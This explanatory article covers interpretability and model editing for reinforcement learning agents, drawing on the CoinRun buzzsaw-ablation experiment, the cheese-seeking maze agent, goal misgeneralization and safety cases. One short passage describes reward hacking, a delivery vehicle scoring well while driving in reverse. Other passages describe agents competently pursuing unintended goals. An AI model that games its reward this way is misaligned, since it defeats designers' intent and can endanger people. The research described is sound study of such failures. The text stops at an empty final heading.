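# Interpretability and Model Editing for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Safety-Critical Settings

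## What a trained agent's goal is, and how it can be read or changed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical score. Researchers have built such agents to play video games, drive vehicles and recommend treatment for hospital patients. A neural network usually chooses the actions. It often has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and inspecting them does not plainly reveal what goal the agent is pursuing. Interpretability methods are used to find out what the network represents and how that produces the agent's actions. Model editing means making a targeted change to a trained model without retraining it.

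Being able to read and change an agent's goal matters most in safety-critical settings, where a wrong action can injure someone. An agent can score well in every test its designers run and still pursue a goal they never intended, so good scores alone are weak grounds for deploying it on a road or in a hospital ward.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step, an agent receives information about the state of its environment, such as the pixels of a game screen or the readings of a car's sensors. It then takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The designers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, so that the agent collects more reward over time.

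"More reward over time" has a standard definition, the expected discounted reward, also called the expected return:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E denotes the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. With γ at 0.999, a coin worth 10 points adds about 9.05 to the sum if the agent reaches it after 100 steps and about 6.06 if it takes 500, so a quicker route to the same coin gives a larger sum. Because the formula contains only numbers, what the designers intended when they chose the rewards can affect the policy only through the situations in which the agent earns them.

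### Outcome, reward and goal

It is easy to confuse the outcome the designers want, the reward they write down, and the goal the trained policy actually steers towards.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle whose reward differs from the outcome its designers want. They want the vehicle to reach its destination before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. These outcomes can't be given to an algorithm as rewards at each step, so the reward function instead rewards the vehicle for getting closer to its target, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A vehicle might score well on this while always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on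 how it carries the goods. That would be reward hacking, caused by the designers leaving something out of the reward.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the policy competently pursues the wrong goal when the situation changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it shared its world with an expert bot that always took the correct route. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included the reward it had received so far. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, its capabilities failed and it got stuck. The agent did worse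 with the misleading bot, which left its capabilities intact but directed them at the wrong goal.

### The moved coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates a new layout for every level. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent, without further training, on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

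The agent still handled the obstacles well. It ran to the right-hand end of the level and generally went straight past the coin.

The strength of this result depends on how often a policy that ignores coins would hit one by chance. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moves or jumps to the right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent repeatedly jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than that baseline predicts,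 so it may have kept a slight tendency to move towards the coin.

"Go right" was a guess about the agent's goal, since "go to the wall" fits most of the same behaviour. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued right through it every time.

In this game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further.

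### Why more testing of the same kind does not help

A toy version of the game shows why testing on levels like the training ones could not have revealed the problem. It has five squares in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts on square 1, the coin is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and every training level has the coin on square 4. One policy always steps towards the coin, and another always steps right.

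Both policies make the same three moves and get the reward on the third, for a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Lengthening the row reduces both returns by the same amount. Even ten thousand new levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not distinguish the policies, because their moves, and therefore recordings of the two agents, would be identical. If the coin is on square 0 instead, the coin-seeking policy turns left and earns 10, while the other earns nothing.

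*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a level as "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Training on such levels never penalises a policy for pursuing the wrong goal optimally.

A few distinguishing levels may not be enough either. If 1% of the levels in the toy game have the coin on square 0, the coin-seeker averages about 8.12 and the right-goer about 8.02. Real training only gets close to the best possible policy, and it can fall short by more than that small gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for returns on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, a policy that pursues only the wrong goal can pass as approximately optimal. In their experiments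 with small mazes, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in two of the environments and about 1% in a third. A designer therefore cannot assume that the 2% that worked in CoinRun would be enough for a car.

### What the word "goal" covers

Here, "goal" describes an agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues count a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and the definition does not require the network to represent any of them. Langosco and colleagues add a test of whether an agent should be described as having a goal. They compare how probable its observed path would be if it were maximising some reward with how probable the path would be if it were following a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. They could compute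 this in a small grid world, but the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

People who want to edit an agent also need a description of its internal structure, and the two descriptions can differ. Suppose the policy in the row of squares computes the score a·c + b, where c is +1 if the coin is to the right, −1 if it is to the left and 0 if no coin is in view. The agent steps right if the score is positive and left if it is negative.

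| a | b | Coin to the right | Coin to the left | No coin in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | left | no preference |
| 0 | 1 | right | right | right |
| 1 | 2 | right | right | right |
| 1 | 0.5 | right | left | right |

All four policies are perfect on the training levels. The one with a = 1 and b = 2 has a working coin detector, and the coin affects its score, but the policy still goes right wherever the coin is. There is therefore no clear answer to whether it "has the goal" of reaching the coin.

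Trained networks can also lack a single, consistent goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that went to the cheese in some mazes and in others to the corner where cheese had been during training. A policy may have several goals that guide its behavior in different circumstances, or habits that don't amount to a goal.

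Agents' preferences are often at least partly consistent, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. They fitted one score per object to each agent's choices, as in chess ratings, and used the scores to predict pairs they had held back. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time, even though nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

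It is harder to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young's agents tended to favour shape over colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Reading an agent

Engineers can understand how a policy works either by building it in a form that people can read (interpretability by design) or by investigating the network after training (post hoc interpretability).

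A short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an action, is the usual example of a readable policy. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through its calculations, and notes that this doesn't depend only on the type of model. A network with a handful of units may be easy to follow, unlike a very deep tree. The inputs must also be meaningful. A tree that tests whether the coin is to the left is readable only if an earlier component has reliably determined this from the pixels.

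Post hoc methods can be applied to networks that already exist, but their results are easier to misread. The CoinRun agent's network had two outputs, the policy and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to improve the policy. Langosco and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall showed up at least as strongly as the coin, but from the maps alone they could not rule out that the coin mattered too. A more informative comparison, of 950 game images with and without a visible coin, found that the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

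Even then, the critic was a poor guide to the policy. Its estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but when the wall was permeable, the agent walked through it. Someone who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall. Changing something and watching what the agent does is generally better evidence of its goal than a picture of what its network responds to.

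### Changing an agent

The remedy most familiar to designers is to change the reward and retrain the agent. In CoinRun, a new reward function would not have helped, because the old one already rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. The training lacked levels with the coin in other places.

Designers can add those levels by hand only if they know which situations to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to automate the search using regret, the gap between a policy's return on a level and the best possible return there. Their training methods keep selecting high-regret levels, and a policy with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels that expose it. In theory, a policy that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret is close to optimal on any mix of the available levels. The most flexible method did very well when the researchers supplied the true best return, even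 when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return in a more complex maze with keys and chests. The approach also requires that designers can generate the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them.

Further training may also fail to remove an earlier goal. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch one object, then retrained them to fetch a different one. Afterwards, the agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first object, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task. The experiment used small mazes and one training run per agent, but the result counts against assuming that new training overwrites an old goal.

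Editing starts from the trained agent and changes one part of it, and there are four places to do that.

Weights are the permanent numbers in the network. In the toy policy with a = 1 and b = 2, lowering b to 0.5 is a weight edit that makes the policy fetch the coin instead of always going right.

Activations, such as c, are the temporary numbers that the network computes for a particular input. If c is overwritten with −1 while the policy with a = 1 and b = 0.5 runs, the agent goes left wherever the coin is. The same edit has no visible effect on the policy with b = 2 because the score is still positive, so the size of an activation edit matters as well as its location.

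If the policy is a readable program, or if someone has made a program that imitates it, an engineer can rewrite a line of the code, as researchers have done with agents for the Atari game Pong. The edit is easy to check, but checking it doesn't show whether an imitating program matches the original network in every situation.

The last place to intervene is outside the policy. Imrie and colleagues describe adding a component that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. This shield leaves the policy's goal unchanged. It can protect people from an agent nobody understands, but only against hazards that its designers anticipated and included in the rule.

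An edit can be quicker than retraining and needs little or no new experience, but it requires an accurate idea of what to change. For example, the policy with a = 0 and b = 1 has the same outward behavior as the one with b = 2, but it ignores the coin, so adjusting b will never make it seek coins.

An edit can also be incomplete or have side effects. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the targeted behaviour across all situations. If a large network has three separate mechanisms that make the agent go right, and an engineer finds only two of them, the edit is incomplete. A side effect is any change in behaviour that was meant to stay the same. If the engineer had lowered b from 2 to 0 instead of 0.5, the agent would fetch every coin it could see, so the edit would look successful in a test that used only levels with visible coins. But with no coin in view, the agent would no longer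 have any reason to move right and explore.

### Assurance and safety cases

Engineers in aviation, defence and medicine ask for assurance, and rarely ask whether a system is safe without qualification. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operating within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Hawkins, Paterson et al. (2021) use the phrase "justified confidence" in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

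A safety case sets out the grounds. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Case*, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives nearly the same definition, with "acceptably safe" in place of "safe". Because the argument covers a particular use in a particular place, the same driving policy would need different evidence for dry motorways by day than for a snowed-in village.

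*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases were developed for systems with a written specification and predictable behaviour. A trained policy has neither, and its test results can depend heavily on where the trials start. In 1,000 trials with random starting positions, Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle reached its destination 60.2% of the time (60% was required), hit the obstacle in 7.56% of trials and spent an average of 15.94 time steps in unsafe zones. The development team counted this as a pass. A separate verification team ran 500 more random trials, with similar results (60.8% success), and another 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. In those 250, success fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements.

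With 1,000 trials, the sampling error on the success rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so 60.2% is a very narrow pass. With 250 trials it is about 3 points, so the drop to 57.6% could be chance. The limit on unsafe zones is also worded as a limit for the vehicle, and an average below 20 does not show that every mission stayed below 20. Still, the only warning came from the trials that the second team aimed at a spot where the policy might fail, not from its random trials.

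After a model is edited, its safety case has to be re-examined. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other AI systems with bodies, recommends that the main claim in a safety case name the exact version of the model, and that the evidence state which changes require fresh validation. Changing even one weight creates a new version. Earlier test results still count as evidence, but only to the extent that someone can show the edit didn't change the tested behaviour. What regulators require after an edit is set by law and differs by field.

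An inspection has found an agent's goal if it produces a description that predicts what the agent does in situations unlike its training. An edit has succeeded if it does everything its makers intended and nothing else. Both judgments depend on the range of situations in question, so the people doing the work have to state that range before anyone can check their results.

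## CoinRun: editing weights so that an agent stops seeing a hazard

Researchers can check a description of part of a network by disabling that part and seeing whether the agent loses the expected ability. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues did this to an agent that played CoinRun. They found what looked like the network's buzzsaw detector, changed the weights by hand so that later layers no longer received its output, and counted how often the agent then ran into buzzsaws.

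This was an early demonstration of model editing in a reinforcement learning agent. The edit tested an analysis by removing one of the agent's abilities, which left the agent less safe. Such tests were rare at the time. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Selder, Fleig and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of interpretability claims.

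### The agent and its network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which hitting an obstacle kills the character at once. Otherwise, a level ends when the agent gets the coin or after 1,000 time steps. These rules make failures easy to classify, so researchers can count how many levels the agent loses to each kind of hazard.

Hilton's team trained their agent for about 2 billion time steps on randomly generated levels. The network has no memory. At each step it receives one 64 by 64 pixel image, and the shades of two small squares in the top left corner show how fast the character is moving. Each of the network's five convolutional layers applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. Each set produces a "channel", a grid of activations showing where in the image a certain pattern appears.

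The network produces a value estimate and probabilities for nine actions. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate amounts to the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for the time it will take.

The team had simplified a standard design to make the network easier to interpret, cutting it from twelve convolutional layers to five and removing the shortcuts that let information skip layers. In the simplified network, most of the recognisable object detectors were in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels.

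### From the value estimate to object detectors

Attribution divides credit for an output among the numbers that produced it. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the slope of the output at that point, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a coin detector adds 0.1 to the value estimate for each unit of activation, up to one unit. If the activation is 2, the slope is zero, so the method gives the detector no credit, although it added 0.1.

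Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which average the slope over a path from zero to the actual activations:

attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

Here a is the set of activations in the third layer, aᵢ is one of them, and F is the part of the network that turns them into the value estimate. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow together from zero to their real size. In the coin example, the slope is 0.1 for half of the path and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.05, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct 0.1. The attributions for one image add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the value estimate and what it would be if every activation in the layer were zero.

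This gives a number for every channel at every position, which is far too many to inspect by eye. To reduce them, the team computed attributions for a few thousand images and put them in a table with one column per channel and one row per position in each image. Attributions can be negative, so they split each row into two, one with the positive values and one with the sizes of the negative values. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. One lists a few "directions", each a weighted combination of channels that tend to matter together, and the other gives the strength of each direction at each position.

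They labeled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left. Most directions were nearly single channels. Researchers have since found interpretable single channels in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes separate channels for the planned movements of the boxes and of the agent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, were no easier to interpret than the channels.

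The CoinRun labels helped explain some of the network's mistakes. The value estimate once fell briefly from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. But the labels were only approximate. For example, the coin direction also responded to one of the speed squares when the character was moving right at full speed.

Attribution also has trouble with objects that always appear together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both splits give the same total, so the reward does not push training toward either one.

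Langosco and colleagues later ran Hilton's published network on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins, as their own agent had. Their levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. Still, the network's coin detector raised its value estimate without making the coin its goal.

### Removing a direction by hand

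The edit itself takes little algebra. Let v be the list of 32 numbers that defines the buzzsaw direction. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes from any set of activations the part that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With only two channels, v = (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (1, 2), the part along v is (1.32, 1.76) and what remains is (−0.32, 0.24). The team multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that this layer responds only to what remains. For a direction that is nearly a single channel, this is almost the same as setting the next layer's weights for that channel to zero.

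The team found the directions using the value estimate, which can be a poor predictor of what an agent will do. But the value estimate and the policy share every layer except the last, so the edit affects both. If the buzzsaw direction had mattered only to the value estimate, the edited agent would have kept dodging buzzsaws.

It did not. The team ran each model on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage it failed, according to what the agent had hit:

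| Model | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After the first edit, the agent died at buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failure rates barely changed. This is strong evidence that the direction carried information about buzzsaws and that the policy used it.

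Hilton and colleagues concluded that neither edit had a statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but after the second edit, failures at right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97, much too large a change to be chance. The team points out that enemies can change direction, so an agent that overlooks an enemy walking left may hit it after it turns. That is plausible, but the counts can't rule out that the edit also made the agent worse at seeing enemies that were moving right all along.

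The team left open whether such edits could improve an agent. That is probably harder than removing a detector, which only requires finding it, because adding a missing ability requires knowing the right weights.

### What the edited agent could still see

The last row of the table shows the effect of complete blindness. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died at them in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore produced (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37), or about 39%, of the increase in buzzsaw deaths that complete blindness would cause. The team tried repeating the procedure but could not exceed about 50% without damaging other abilities.

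The 39% is a ratio of failure rates, not the share of buzzsaws that the agent overlooked. It shows that the network had other ways of detecting them. Because the team had removed the shortcuts between layers, the remaining information must have passed through the same layer, in combinations of channels that the edit did not change.

More recent work on language models suggests why such backup routes are easy to miss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how the small language model GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Three components are mainly responsible for supplying the name. Removing all three changed the model's original margin of 2.57 for the right name by only 0.28, because eight backup components compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects of all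 these components.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any measurement of single components in the intact network. They therefore measure each component's importance before and after removing the main ones and look for the largest increases. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other component about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

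Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time rather than switching on when it fails. When the main component is removed, they stop opposing it, and this looks like compensation. The researchers weakened the main signal in steps instead of simply deleting components. Of the 81 downstream directions the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion, which is hard to reconcile with a backup that activates only after a failure.

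A simpler possibility in CoinRun is that several buzzsaw detectors are always active together. Hilton's results fit any of these explanations because the team either left a direction in or removed it completely. Which explanation is right matters for a complete edit, because attribution on the intact network has a fair chance of finding detectors that are always active but can miss a dormant one entirely.

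### How large a side effect could go unnoticed

The rate of failures involving left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16% after the buzzsaw edit. This is weak evidence that the edit didn't affect those failures, because 0.16% is only 16 failures in 10,000 levels, and a count that small varies a good deal by chance.

The standard error of one such rate is √(0.0016 × 0.9984 / 10,000), or about 0.04 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times as large, about 0.057 points. By the usual 95% standard, a difference must be about 1.96 times that, or 0.11 points, to count as evidence of a real change. The test would therefore probably have missed an increase in these failures from 0.16% to nearly 0.27%, a rise of about two thirds.

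The test would miss a real change of 0.11 points at least half the time, because chance would often make the measured difference smaller. It would detect a rise four times out of five only if the failure rate reached about 0.36%, more than double the original.

Buzzsaw deaths can also hide side effects, since an agent that dies at a buzzsaw never meets the enemies further on. In the row for invisible buzzsaws, where the network's weights were unchanged, failures at left-moving enemies fell from 16 levels to 5, probably in part because nearly a third of the levels had already ended at a buzzsaw.

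"No measurable effect" therefore means that, on levels like those in the test, the edit probably changed the rate of deaths at left-moving enemies by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Over a million levels, that could still mean 1,100 extra deaths. To detect changes a tenth as large, the team would have needed 100 times as many levels. Running that many tests is feasible in a simple game but much harder on a road.

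These figures also would not show whether editing made the agent take longer to reach the coin or behave differently in levels unlike the training ones.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found the third convolutional layer much easier to interpret than the others. They noticed that this layer seemed to locate objects, and that CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and fixed rules.

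They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features of a given kind if and only if its training varies enough in that respect. An agent that sees few layouts can memorise them, but one that constantly meets new layouts needs detectors that work in any layout. They did not expect variety always to be enough, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

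To test the idea, they trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's eight main features were interpretable, considering whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The figures below are averages over the two agents, and those in the last column are also averaged over the two researchers.

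| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed almost all of those levels, but only about 63% of new ones. In one such agent, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. The agent's features also picked out irrelevant background objects.

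"Understanding RL Vision" calls the hypothesis "highly unproven" and describes several flaws in the experiment. The ratings were subjective and noisy. The researchers rated features without seeing the number of training levels, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the value estimates were. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. The averages also hide large disagreements. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%.

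Another experiment complicates the hypothesis. The team tried to generate images that would strongly activate chosen neurons, but got only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects did not improve the images. The team suspected that the agent could still solve the game using visual shortcuts. If so, the important factor is how much variety the network must handle to solve the task.

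No one appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment, though some later results are relevant. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports initial evidence that models trained on more kinds of mathematical task develop richer internal representations. However, these models were not reinforcement learning agents, and richer representations are not necessarily easier to interpret.

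Selder and colleagues trained agents to press coloured buttons with a simulated arm. Agents trained with moving buttons relied more on seeing the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones did. This fits the idea that variety discourages memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network's features became more readable. The agents trained with moving buttons also performed much worse, so the groups differed in skill as well.

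The closest challenge comes from a University of Cape Town master's thesis, summarised in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. The thesis studies an agent with Hilton's reduced design, which has five convolutional layers. The agent was trained on unlimited random levels of Heist, a maze game in which it collects up to three coloured keys to reach a gem. The first layer had channels that specialised in particular objects. But in the later layers examined, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of those later layers showed the same pattern.

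This evidence comes from one game and mostly from one saved version of one network. The CoinRun edit was so simple because the hazard had its own channel, and the evidence from Heist is a reason not to expect that of every object. Removing one of the shared channels in Heist could affect how the agent responds to every key and the gem. The evidence doesn't refute the diversity hypothesis, because the author could still make sense of the channels by following their activations through whole episodes.

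## The maze agent: locating a goal and moving it

Unlike Hilton, whose edit changed what an agent could see, Mini and colleagues tried to change where an agent goes. They searched a maze-solving network for activations that mark the agent's destination, overwrote them while the network was running, and checked whether the agent went somewhere else.

The agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns 10 points for reaching the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner, which is a partial case of goal misgeneralization. The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze.

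### Predicting the agent's choice

The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner often start out together and then split at a square the team called the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and set aside those that had no decision square or had the cheese in its training region. Always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

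To improve on that guess, the team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They fitted it to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. Three measurements were enough to predict the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The larger any of these was, the less likely the agent was to fetch the cheese.

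Measuring the maze cut the error rate in predicting which of its two destinations the agent would choose from 28.6% to 17.6%, so the choice depends at least partly on the layout. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. The same figures would fit a network that always weighs both destinations but is less attracted to the cheese when it is further away. Neither description covers the mazes in which the agent goes to a third place and stays there.

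The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because discounting penalises extra steps, so an agent that maximised its reward would have no reason to care how close the cheese looks in the image. The team interprets the effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers cheese-seeking. The evidence is fairly thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered accuracy only to 81.7%. When the team repeated the analysis on 13 networks with different training regions, the effect had the expected sign in nine, vanished in three and reversed in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered in all 13, and leaving it out lowered accuracy for the main network to 75.9%.

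### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. When they moved the cheese, a patch of activation visibly moved with it in eleven of the channels. Channel 55, for example, was positive at the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

A channel's activations can track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does. The team tested for an effect by resampling, which replaces some activations with those the same network computes for a different image. Suppose the agent is at the decision square of maze A. The researchers run the network on maze B, copy the eleven channels' activations from that run into the run on maze A, and let the later layers finish the calculation. The other 117 channels keep their activations from maze A.

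If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying their values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different the walls are. Copying them from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often redirect the agent. This test has an advantage over setting the channels to zero because the network produced every copied value, although the combination may be new.

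In 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from a maze with cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The sampling error is at most about 3.5 percentage points on each figure, too small to explain the gap. Because 11% is well above zero, the channels must also carry information besides the cheese's position. Even the 40% figure shouldn't be expected to reach 100%, because the new position may lie in the same direction as the old one, or in a place where the agent would ignore cheese anyway.

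A second measurement gave weaker support. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters more for the first group, as expected. But even with the cheese in the same place, copying those channels disturbed the agent more than copying the random ones did. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on actions. The average also includes many corridor squares where the agent has no real choice, so large changes at a few junctions can have little effect on it.

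### Setting one activation to +5.5

To move the agent's destination, the researchers chose a target square, found the matching position in channel 55 and set that single activation to +5.5 at every step. This is about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese, which is around 0.6. The agent often walked to the target area and ignored the cheese. The edit doesn't change the weights, so the agent goes back to normal once the researchers stop overwriting the activation.

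To measure their control over the agent, they used a normalised path probability:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of moves on the direct route to the target, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the policy gives each correct move. Taking the t-th root makes long and short routes comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 over all possible targets when the team edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

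These averages describe individual moves, not how often the agent reaches its target. If every correct move on a ten-move route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the route without deviating only about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It would arrive more often than that because it can pause or turn back after a mistake. The team removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements, so the averages don't show how well the edit works when cheese is present.

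Control was worst for squares far from the agent's usual route, which runs from the bottom left to the top right. The edit made the agent more likely to reach squares at every distance from that route, but the distant ones had a low probability to begin with and remained hard to reach.

### Why some cheese-seeking circuits must be missing

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. If only the eleven channels carried the position of the cheese, writing a position into them should work about as well as placing cheese there. Mini and colleagues therefore infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits, which they did not find. Because all the information that reaches the later layers passes through the edited layer, these circuits would have to use some of its remaining 117 channels.

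The inference is plausible, but the edit was a crude imitation of cheese. It put one inflated value into each channel, whereas real cheese produces a patch of activations with a certain shape. That difference may explain some of the shortfall. It would be fairer to copy the activations in all eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square, then check whether real cheese still works better.

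Missed circuits matter more than weak control to anyone who wants to remove a goal. An engineer who deleted the eleven channels could not assume that the agent had stopped seeking cheese. Similarly, Hilton's agent could still avoid many buzzsaws after its main detector was removed.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

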